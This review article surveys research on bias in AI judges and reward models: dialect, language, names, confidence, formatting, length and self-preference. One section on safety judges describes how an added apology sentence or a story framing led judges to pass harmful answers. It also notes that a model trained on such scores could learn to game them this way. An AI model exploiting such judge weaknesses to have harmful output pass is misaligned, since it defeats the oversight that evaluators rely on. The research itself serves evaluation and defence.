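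That gap may have a cause other than bias. If pupils from one country have had more practice at reading English than at speaking it, matching on reading and writing would overstate their speaking ability. The method works only if the matching measure is precise and unbiased, and reflects the same ability as the judge's score.

The largest recent use of this method on a model judge matched essays imprecisely. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a version of Gemma 3 trained for grading to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test, by writers with 11 first languages. Human raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within each band, writers with European first languages scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than writers with East Asian ones, on a scale of 0 to 5.

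Gayed acknowledges that the bands are wide enough to hide real differences in quality, and the published figures strengthen that concern. Humans rated 61% of the German speakers' essays as high but only 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German essays probably sit nearer the top of each band. Ranking all 11 languages by the judge's apparent favour gives almost the same order as ranking them by their share of high-rated essays (rank correlation about 0.96). Imprecise matching would produce this pattern even if the judge were fair. The judge may also be biased, but this comparison can't show how much.

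Errors in the human scores can also make a judge look biased. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli's judges appeared to overmark the fifth with the lowest human scores by 62 points and undermark the fifth with the highest by 216. But some essays were in the bottom group only because their human scores were too low, and some were in the top group only because theirs were too high. Sunkavalli then used four sets of English essays that two people had scored independently, sorting the essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other's. The pattern held on two sets, disappeared on one and reversed on one.

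An evaluator comparing groups could adapt this design. If the second rater also gives one group lower scores among responses that the first rater scored the same, that part of the gap doesn't come from the judge alone. The software package *aiDIF*, from causalfragility-lab, makes a related comparison. It subtracts the gap between groups under human scoring from the gap under AI scoring. A result of zero means only that the judge reproduced the human gap, including any bias in it.

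The two sets of scores also need a common scale. The package can estimate one by assuming that most questions have no group-specific shift. A judge that penalised a dialect equally on every question would violate that assumption, and the adjustment could remove the penalty the evaluator was looking for. Matched pairs are better suited to detecting a uniform penalty.

### Why accurate comparisons can hide a bias

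Developers often validate a judge by showing that it picks the better of two answers, but this test can miss a bias completely. If a judge adds two points to every answer in one language, both answers in a pair in that language gain two points and the better one still wins. Correlation with human scores can also miss this kind of bias. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient scored the same essays 219 points higher on average than the harshest.

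*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a study of 23 languages. One reward model chose the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With a single cutoff for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. On a loaded question about free speech and hate speech, it correctly scored the answer that challenged the premise higher in both languages. But the answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English, below the cutoff, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

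*MuRating* (2025) found that GPT-4o also gave parallel Arabic and Spanish texts different scores on a 1-to-10 scale, mainly in the middle of the scale, while pairwise judgments were steadier. Each plotted score averaged 20 evaluations, so run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Pairwise judging is sensible for ranking texts within one language. An evaluator who plans to use absolute scores or a cutoff has to test those scores directly. A pairwise judge also needs its own test if it will compare answers written in different styles or languages.

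## Bias across dialects, languages and social groups

Much of the research on how judges treat different groups of writers concerns African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which some researchers call African American Language. The dialect has its own consistent grammar, in which "she busy" means she is busy right now and "she be busy" means she is busy all the time. A judge that treats such forms as mistakes could mark down a good answer because of its dialect. Other studies compare different languages, English essays by people with different first languages, and texts that differ only in a person's name.

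### Dialect in reward models

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They used rule-based software to translate the prompts and answers into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), then checked how often each model still scored the better answer higher. All 17 models were less accurate in AAVE, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the answer with the PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

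Both answers in each comparison were in the same dialect, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the models give AAVE lower scores. The researchers tested this separately by comparing each model's scores for the same answer in AAVE and in mainstream English. Every model scored the mainstream version higher on average. Cohen's d, calculated here as the average gap within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those gaps, ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

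The result changed when people rather than software wrote the AAVE. On 2,365 such pairs, most of them tweets, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAVE and two favoured neither. However, the tweets came without prompts, so the models had to score them as replies to an empty message. AAVE speakers who reviewed the software's output gave it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, and one translated answer contains the misspelling "uploat". Some of the lower scores for the software's AAVE may therefore be a penalty for odd spelling. The 4-point loss of accuracy depends on the same software, so AAVE written by people might cause a smaller loss.

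When the prompt was in AAVE, all 17 models also scored a reply in mainstream English higher than the same reply in AAVE. Whether that is a bias depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAVE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAVE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

The dialect of a question may also affect a judge's score. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, had ten reward models score the correct answers to reasoning problems. Each problem appeared once in standard English and once in AAVE, with the same answer. Eight of the ten models had a significant gap between the two scores, and all ten gave higher scores with standard English on some tasks and with AAVE on others. Averaged over the models, answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 higher when the problem was in standard English, while answers to logic and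 planning problems scored 0.08 and 0.14 higher when it was in AAVE. There was no clear difference in maths.

These averages mean little in themselves because reward models use different scales, but the effects were small, with d no higher than 0.25. They would largely cancel out in a comparison of two chatbots on the same questions. They matter more when an evaluator tests whether one chatbot serves two groups of users equally well, because the judge could score the two groups' answers differently even if they are equally good.

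Elle also had reward models score isolated word fragments as answers to a fixed question. Fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than those found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate". The fragments differ in meaning as well as dialect, so the higher scores aren't good evidence that the models prefer dialect, but they make it unlikely that these models simply penalise dialect words wherever they appear.

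### Judgments about the writer

Prompted judges have shown a more consistent bias when asked about the writer or the tone of the text. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 AAVE tweets, each paired with a human rewrite in standard English. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. When the models rated each tweet separately, the AAVE versions received worse ratings on nearly every trait, though many of the gaps were small. Cohen's d was about 0.6 to 0.7 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination.

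The researchers then put both versions in one prompt, and most gaps grew. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. A test that scores versions one at a time could underestimate the bias of a judge that will compare answers side by side. Naming the dialects in the paired prompt widened the gaps further for two of the three models. Other Llama models had biases in the same direction, but pairing didn't consistently increase them.

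Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They answered yes-or-no questions about short texts in AAVE and standard English. These are the average differences:

| Question about the text or writer | Change in "yes" answers for AAVE, in percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
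|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

These gaps are very large, but some of the difference in professional tone may come from informality. The AAVE versions included spellings such as "gon'" and dropped the final g from words, which can look casual in any dialect. A lower rating for intelligence is much harder to defend when both versions say the same thing. The study also used only 15 pairs of texts for most questions and 20 for anger and toxicity. Each model judged every text up to 50 times, but repetition can't show how it would treat other texts.

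Neither study tested how models judge whether an answer is correct or useful. A judge could rate a tweet as inarticulate and still give full marks to a correct explanation in the same dialect. The results are most relevant to judges that assess tone, professionalism or job candidates, and they are a reason for caution about rubrics that include such criteria.

### Toxicity across 60 varieties

Toxicity research covers many more dialects but is less informative about bias. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) had five models judge the toxicity of the same statements in 60 language varieties, including dialects of Arabic, Finnish and English. They found that the models were sensitive to dialect, but that disagreement with human verdicts was the more persistent problem. In an earlier version (Faisal and colleagues, 2024), three small models on average matched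 the human rating 49% of the time and had a "dialectal consistency" of 96%.

The second figure sounds reassuring, but it measures only whether a judge is equally accurate in each dialect:

consistency = 1 − average absolute difference in accuracy between the standard variety and its dialects

Suppose a judge rates half the standard texts correctly and the other half as less toxic than they are. It also rates half the dialect texts correctly, but it rates the other half as more toxic than they are. Its accuracy is 50% in both varieties, so its consistency is 100%, even though it is severely biased against the dialect. When accuracy is as low as 49%, many of the errors could follow this pattern. Comparing the average toxicity score in each variety would reveal it.

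Most of the dialect text came from translation models or rule-based software. The exception was a set of Bengali sentences that one speaker from Dhaka rephrased aloud and a speech recognition program transcribed. One of the three models, a version of Mistral NeMo, was much less consistent than the others, at 92% overall and 86% on Latvian. The other two both scored above 98%, so the 96% average is not representative of any of the three.

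### Classroom mathematics

The best evidence on grading schoolwork comes from Siedahmed and colleagues, who found no penalty for African American Vernacular English (AAVE). In their study of real maths answers, GPT-4o graded 394 originals and edited controls from 0 to 4, with one AAVE feature changed to standard English in each control. The originals scored 0.02 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher.

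This is stronger than an ordinary non-significant result, because the whole interval lies within 0.2 points of zero. The correct interval may be even narrower, because the published one is about as wide as it would be if the analysis had ignored the pairing.

The result applies only to these small edits, not to the dialect as a whole. The answers averaged only about 1.4 out of 4, so there was less room to mark them down than there would be with good answers. In earlier essay tests that the researchers cite, GPT-4 was biased against AAVE grammar, though slightly less than human graders were. A judge might well ignore grammar when checking a maths explanation but penalise it in an essay.

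In a second prompt, Siedahmed and colleagues listed the four AAVE features and told GPT-4o not to penalise them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the controls. These increases don't establish that the first prompt had been penalising dialect, because the prompts differed in other ways. The second dropped the requirement that complete and correct work come "with complete explanation or justification" to earn a 4, and it described the students as seventh graders instead of middle schoolers.

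A more lenient rubric could raise the scores of both versions, so the rise can't be credited to the dialect instruction alone. The originals gained 0.08 points more than the controls, which might reflect the edited features. But the originals and controls didn't differ significantly under either prompt, so this is weak evidence of an earlier penalty. A third prompt that added only the dialect instruction would have shown how much it contributed.

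### Different languages

Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges tended to give higher scores to answers in languages with less training data, even though models usually perform worse in those languages. They used RewardBench and professional translations of it to compare scores for the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. Four prompted judges rated the answers from 1 to 5, and their averages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Four reward models showed a similar pattern, with English lowest of all. Languages with a smaller share of web pages tended to get higher reward scores (rank correlation −0.81).

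These shifts can change many decisions. When the researchers set one cutoff for all languages at the median score, the reward models' acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. The largest differences were smaller for two additional prompted judges, at 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B.

The researchers suspected that judges give higher scores to texts they are less certain about. They measured uncertainty by how improbable the whole answer was under a model. Languages with more uncertainty got higher reward scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. However, language still helped predict the score after they accounted for uncertainty, and within a single language, less predictable answers to chat prompts mostly scored lower. Uncertainty may therefore explain part of the bias, but something specific to each language also seems to matter.

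A separate adjustment for each language reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 61% on average. It can't eliminate them, because the spread of scores and which answers score higher also vary by language. The adjustment also requires the evaluator to identify the language correctly. In a test with Hindi content inside an English frame, a standard detection tool labelled 44% of the mixed texts as English. Applying the English cutoff to this material raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

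Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, tested pairwise judgments instead of scores, using all 419 items of LLMBar, a benchmark in which one of two answers objectively follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1-mini translated every item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four inexpensive judges then compared the answers in each version and in both orders. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of their verdicts on the translated versions differed from their verdicts on the English version. Swapping the order of the answers in English changed a similar share of verdicts, 12.1%.

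All four judges were most accurate in English, by 1.6 to 6 points. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the published figures imply that about 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese, while about 4% went from wrong to right. Mixed text also made the judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the answers changed 22% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in the mixed version, compared with 10% in English.

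Yin also asked the judges to compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation. They declared a tie in 82% to 98% of comparisons, and when they chose one, they picked the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, preferred Chinese in 15% of comparisons and English in 3%. The judges had no general preference for English, even though they made better decisions in it.

Some of the verdicts may have changed for reasons other than language. Judges can vary between runs even at temperature zero, and Yin didn't rerun the English comparisons to measure how many verdicts would have changed anyway. No bilingual reader checked the translations either. LLMBar contains deliberately subtle mistakes, and a translation that blurred one of them would make the correct verdict harder to reach. An automatic check for missing text and changed numbers flagged 19 items, and excluding them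 lowered the range only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%, but the check didn't test for changes in meaning.

### Writers with different first languages

A judge can also treat people differently when they all write in English. In Gayed's study of 12,100 TOEFL essays, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages whose essays human raters had put in the same band. Among essays that humans rated low, the model placed 52% of those by the European group in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by the East Asian group.

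A shortage of training essays from some groups seems unlikely to explain the score differences, though Gayed considered the possibility. The training set had 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the Korean speakers scored below the average for their band and the Spanish speakers above it. Hindi speakers also scored well above average, so the division isn't simply between European writers and everyone else.

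The wide bands could also explain the Hindi speakers' scores. Human raters put 58% of Hindi speakers' essays in the high band, a larger share than for any other group except German speakers. Matched pairs, like those in the peer-review comparison of native and non-native phrasing, avoid this problem.

### Names and student profiles

Some prompts for AI judges include the name or profile of the person who wrote the text. In a second experiment, Törnberg inserted 200 first names associated with different ethnic groups into 211 short biographies. The same 19 models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the people described. The study compared each of four minority groups with white people on every question for every model. Of these 2,964 comparisons, 116 showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

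Most of the effects were a few percentage points, far smaller than the effects of dialect. Models were 6 points less likely to call people with Black-associated names self-disciplined. They were 4 points more likely to call people with Asian-associated names intelligent, and nearly 4 points less likely to call them confident. Often 17 or 18 of the 19 models showed an effect in the same direction, so the small effects probably aren't all due to chance.

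Hiring was an exception. All 19 models were more likely to call people hireable if they had Black- or Arab-associated names, by an average of 3 and 8 points respectively. Törnberg suggests that developers may have trained their models to avoid a well-known form of discrimination and overcorrected, although the experiment didn't test this. Someone who audited the models using only names would have concluded that they favoured Black applicants, but the same models were 31 points less likely to call someone hireable when the text was in AAVE.

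Results from biographies may not apply to student work, because a grader that has an essay to read may rely less on a name. Submitting identical work with different student profiles tests this directly. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of research on language models in education, cites a finding that prompts with male-associated names got more confident or positive assessments than the same prompts with female-associated names. The simplest precaution is to remove names and profiles before grading. Dialect is harder to remove because it's part of the text the judge has to read.

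### Why a result for one judge doesn't carry over

The clearest evidence comes from two studies that share many of the same texts. The 2,019 tweet pairs used by Kondapally and colleagues also make up most of the human-written pairs in the study by Mire and colleagues. In the first study, three prompted models rated the writers of AAVE tweets worse on nearly every trait. In the second, more reward models scored the AAVE versions higher than scored them lower. The studies used different models and different tasks. Rating a tweet for intelligence invites stereotyping, which scoring it as a chatbot's reply may not.

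Further training can also reverse a bias. Elle compared reward models from the research institute Ai2 built on different versions of Llama 8B. The model built on the base version gave scores 0.41 higher on average when the problem was in standard English, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version gave scores 0.19 higher when it was in AAVE. Applying a correction based on the first model to the second would have made the second model's bias worse.

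The same judge can show different amounts of language bias depending on whether it scores answers or compares them. GPT-4.1-mini's average scores differed by about 0.6 points between languages in the study by Zhou and colleagues, but it declared a tie in 96% of Yin's comparisons between an English answer and its Chinese translation. The scores covered many more languages, so the choice of languages may explain part of the difference.

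Published results can help identify which groups and features to test, but the test has to use the judge, prompt, task and format that will be used in practice. This is especially important for the strongest models of late 2026, because none of these studies tested them as judges.

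## Bias toward confidence, formality, formatting and length

Judges also react to features that vary among all writers, such as how confident, formal, neatly formatted or long a text is. The research on confidence and on whether judges favour answers from their own model includes models released in 2026, so it is more current than most of the dialect research.

### Confident and cautious papers

The most thorough test of bias toward confident writing is the October 2026 peer-review experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. It used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each paper, with instructions to keep every claim, number and citation. In one example, a task "poses a clear methodological challenge" in the confident version and "appears challenging" in the cautious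 one.

Six models reviewed the versions separately and rated them from 1 to 10, with an acceptance cutoff of 4.5. All six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, with ratios ranging from 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives percentages of the 504 papers, leaving out ties.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
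|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma3 | 52 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM4.7 | 55 | 19 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |

Most of the differences were small. Claude's average score was 4.6 for confident papers and 4.2 for cautious ones, but it accepted 18 percentage points fewer of the cautious papers because so many of its scores were near the cutoff. All six reviewers also gave confident papers higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, so they were treating confident wording as a sign of better science, not just clearer writing.

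Native and non-native phrasing made no significant difference to any reviewer's overall ratings in the main test, even for the four that passed the positive control, although four reviewers gave native-style papers higher marks for clarity. Confidence mattered much more than phrasing. In a test of 126 papers that varied both, Claude scored the confident non-native version above the cautious native one on 24% of papers, and the reverse on 4%.

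The reviewers seem to have penalised caution more than they rewarded confidence. All six scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions above them. The originals had 1.5 hedging words per thousand, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. The experiment therefore compares fairly normal writing with unusually heavy hedging, and the effect on real papers is probably smaller.

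A follow-up with three of the reviewers tested hedging separately. The researchers used simple rules to add words such as "may" to the confident papers, which raised the rate of hedging words from 0.7 to 7.0 per thousand. All three reviewers gave the altered papers lower scores overall. Claude lowered its score for 39% of them and raised it for 6%. Removing words of certainty, such as "clearly", significantly changed only Claude's scores.

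This suggests that hedging is the main cause. However, adding words of certainty to the cautious papers also lowered their scores with all three reviewers. Inserting words by rule can make prose awkward or contradictory, so clumsy editing may explain part of the penalty for added hedges.

Comparing the AI reviewers with people would not have revealed their preference for confidence. On the original papers, Claude's scores were closer to the average of the human reviewers than another human's scores were (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 means identical). That measure favours a judge that gives middling scores to everything, but Claude also scored accepted papers above rejected ones about 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Of the three models compared with people, Claude agreed with them most and had the strongest preference for confidence.

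No people reviewed the rewritten papers, so human reviewers might have marked down the cautious versions too. The case for bias is stronger when an answer key exists. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges by adding expressions of certainty or doubt to answers without changing whether the answers were correct. Most judges were biased against these expressions, especially those showing doubt.

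### Informal essays

Jadhav and colleagues tested how AI judges score essays with informal language, non-native phrasing or grammar errors. Despite the instruction to ignore style, Llama 3.3 70B deducted 1.90 points for informal language, 1.35 for non-native phrasing and 0.60 for grammar errors. Qwen 2.5 72B deducted 1.20, 0.90 and 0.30 for the same three features.

The essay estimates are fairly precise, even with only 20 essays, because nearly all of the essays lost a similar amount. The published effect size implies a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.1 points for Llama's informality penalty. The maths results are less precise, with an interval of about −0.3 to 1.0 for the same penalty. Qwen's deduction of 0.40 for non-native phrasing in maths was statistically significant. In programming, most average penalties were close to zero.

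A more serious doubt is whether the rewritten essays kept their arguments. A casual rewrite could easily drop a qualification or make the evidence vaguer, and a judge would be right to mark it down. The researchers wrote the original essays themselves and reported no independent check of the rewrites. The penalties for grammar errors are the smallest, but they may be the safest evidence of bias, because a misspelling or a missing article is least likely to change the argument.

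### Markdown and length

Soumik measured formatting, length and position bias with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. A judge's bias score is the share of pairs in which it chose one kind of answer minus the share in which it chose the other. A score of 0.76 for markdown, with no ties, would mean the judge chose markdown 88% of the time and plain prose 12%. Soumik showed each formatting pair in both orders, so a preference for the first answer can't explain the result.

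For length, a model expanded answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. These are the scores under a simple prompt:

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The length scores come from only 50 pairs, which gives them a margin of error of up to about 0.28. Claude's apparent preference for short answers could therefore be due to chance, but Gemini Pro's and Llama's preferences for long ones probably aren't.

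All five judges could recognise when extra length was useful. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer to about 40% of its length, and the judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

Soumik's position scores never exceeded 0.04, but they came from comparing two identical answers, which are easy to recognise as a tie. They therefore don't rule out an effect of order when the answers differ. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that GPT-4o preferred neither position when the answers were identical. When it compared answers from two different models, swapping their order changed the models' win rates by 15 percentage points.

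More recent judges also tend to favour longer answers, although it's unclear how much of this is bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. An answer twice as long as another from the same model ranked about 1.3 places higher out of eight. But longer answers often contain more information, and completeness was one of the five grading criteria. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened answers without changing their meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points.

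### Apologies and stories in safety tests

Safety judges decide whether an answer to a risky request is harmful, or which of two answers is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 of them on topics including misinformation and self-harm. They added one sentence to the start of existing answers: "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The rest of each answer was unchanged, so any harmful content was still there.

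The judges could declare a tie, but most preferred the version with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo preferred it to the original by 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o by 83. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus had almost no preference.

The effect was much smaller when the judges compared two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the judges, and by less with most of the others. That is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. Larger judges weren't consistently more resistant, and neither were judges that agreed more with human annotators.

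Narrative style can also hide harmful content from AI judges. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a model rewrote answers as stories, and three specialised judges then wrongly passed a larger share of the unsafe ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Human verdicts barely changed. Turning the answers into bullet points made the judges slightly more accurate.

All of these judges are old, but small models are still risky to use as judges. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters often labelled harmful answers as evasive when the request was framed as fiction or in the past tense. One such grader understated the success of attacks on a model's safeguards by a factor of more than 20.

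### Judges that grade their own model's answers

A judge may score its own model's answers highly because it is biased or because they are good. Answer keys can help separate these causes. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions covered maths, general knowledge and programming, and all had checkable answers.

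When the stronger models chose their own answers, those answers were usually better. On maths questions where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 950 of 1,000 such pairs, and it always picks its own answer in those. If it also picks its own answer in 43 of the other 50, then 950 of its 993 votes for itself, or about 96%, are still correct.

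The 86% looks like favouritism, but a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and kept the right answer it was competing against:

self-preference = chance of choosing its own wrong answer − chance of choosing another model's wrong answer

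In their version of the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54% chance of winning. The published self-preference of 20 percentage points implies that it gave other models' wrong answers 34%. That estimate rests on only 20 questions. Llama 3.1 70B had no self-preference left on the same test. Across all their experiments, the control removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference, though larger Qwen models still had a clear bias on several tasks.

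An evaluator still has reason to worry about the 90%. A model used as a judge makes its own mistakes on exactly the questions that are hard for it, while rival models also make mistakes on questions it can answer. It will therefore tend to catch more of its rivals' mistakes than its own, even if it has no preference for its own writing.

Ansari and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each of the eight models answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared rankings of the same answer:

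bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

If the other judges rank an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 1.2 places. All eight judges had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places and ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures slightly overstate how much judges favor their own answers, because the other seven judges also favor theirs, which pushes the remaining answers down. If all eight did so equally, this effect would account for an eighth of the average bias, or about 0.15 places.

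Win rates alone would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but most of those wins were probably deserved, since its answers also had the best average rank across the panel. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing ones, but that was still slightly higher than the other judges ranked them.

Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the average bias by 0.09 places, so the bias must come from the answers themselves and not the names. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that judges favour text they would have been likely to write, which could include good text. A model that tends to write thorough answers will probably also score them highly, and doctors might agree with its scores. The physicians' review was still incomplete when the results came out, so the study can't show which judges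 were right.

Self-preference doesn't appear in every evaluation. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient toward models from their own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) did find self-preference on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with detailed rubrics. The bias was comparatively low on instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify.

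### When style is evidence of quality

When a stylistic feature such as clarity is part of what is being judged, scoring it separately can keep it from affecting the scores for other qualities. The reviewers who gave native-style papers higher marks for clarity, but not for soundness or overall quality, did roughly what a fair human reviewer might do.

Formatting is more useful for some tasks than others. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on maths questions. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose. A numbered list can make a long solution easier to follow, so part of the preference for markdown on technical questions may be justified.

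Soumik's human comparison doesn't show how large that part is. Soumik was one of the two annotators, and the two agreed on just 53% of the pairs, so their 57% preference for markdown is only a rough guide. An evaluator who cares about formatting should ask more readers and measure their preferences separately for each type of question.

Style can also be a clue to quality without being part of it. Models often apologise when they refuse harmful requests, so an apology is real evidence that an answer is safe. Suppose half of all answers are safe, and that 80% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones contain an apology. A judge that looked only for apologies would be right 85% of the time:

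0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.85

The judge would also pass every harmful answer that began with "I'm sorry". A developer could exploit this by training a model to apologise first, and a model trained on the judge's scores could learn to do so without anyone intending it.

A judge that can read the evidence should assess it directly instead of treating hedging as a sign of weakness. Authors may hedge because their evidence is weak, so penalising hedging could improve predictions of quality on average. But it also penalises careful authors for admitting doubts that others leave out, which gives researchers a reason to overstate their results.

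### How style bias becomes group bias

A judge can disadvantage a group without any information about who belongs to it. Suppose informality costs an essay 1.90 points, as it did with Llama, and that 50% of one group's essays are informal compared with 10% of another's. If the essays are equally good, the first group's average will be lower by

(0.50 − 0.10) × 1.90 = 0.76 points.

An audit could easily miss the gap that a style penalty creates between groups. If it compared informal essays from one group with informal essays from the other, it would find that the judge treated them alike, because adjusting for style removes the gap. To estimate the gap, an evaluator can measure the penalty with matched pairs and count how often each group uses the style in real work.

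AI judges could also favor confident wording in hiring. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gave the lowest marks to interview answers with tentative wording such as "I try to be constructive". Some of those answers were also short and general, so the low marks may be partly fair. But if one group of applicants speaks more tentatively than another equally capable group, any penalty for tentative wording will lower the first group's marks more.

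In the peer-review experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the native-style papers contained more hedging words than the non-native-style ones, at 2.3 per thousand compared with 1.5. The rewriting instructions had asked for a wider range of such expressions, based on research into how native and non-native writers differ. If real papers follow the same pattern, a penalty for hedging would work slightly against native writers, contrary to what one might expect. Such a penalty could also have hidden a small preference for native phrasing in the experiment's main test.

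The type of non-native writing matters too. Jadhav and colleagues found large penalties for essays with obvious errors, such as "2x is becoming 8", while Macharla Vasu and colleagues found no overall penalty for non-native writing that was grammatical and publishable. The two studies also used different judges and kinds of text, so the errors may not fully explain the difference. A judge that treats experienced researchers fairly could still mark down students who are learning English.

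## Reducing a judge's bias by changing its instructions or setup

An evaluator who finds a bias can change the judge's prompt, run the judge more than once, or alter the text it reads. Switching to a stronger model may help but is rarely enough. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant negative cues to answers, such as a note that earlier reviewers had disliked them. On a ten-point scale, the cues lowered scores by an average of 0.85 points when Llama 3.1 8B was the judge and 0.36 when GPT-4.1 was. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still highly susceptible to several.

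### Telling the judge to ignore a feature

Adding a sentence to the prompt is easy, but it didn't stop the judges tested by Jadhav and colleagues from penalising informal essays. A warning seems to work better against some other biases. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three judges pairs of answers to factual questions. In one test, the wrong answer cited invented experts and the right answer was stated plainly. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, and Gemma 4 26B did so 51.0% of the time. A warning about false authority raised these figures to 90.6% and 74.8%.

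Warnings about formatting slightly lowered the accuracy of all three judges, and warnings about length changed it by at most 1.2 points. Some of the gains against fake citations may be overcorrection, because the citations were always in the wrong answer and a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. An evaluator who copies this test should put citations in the right answer half the time.

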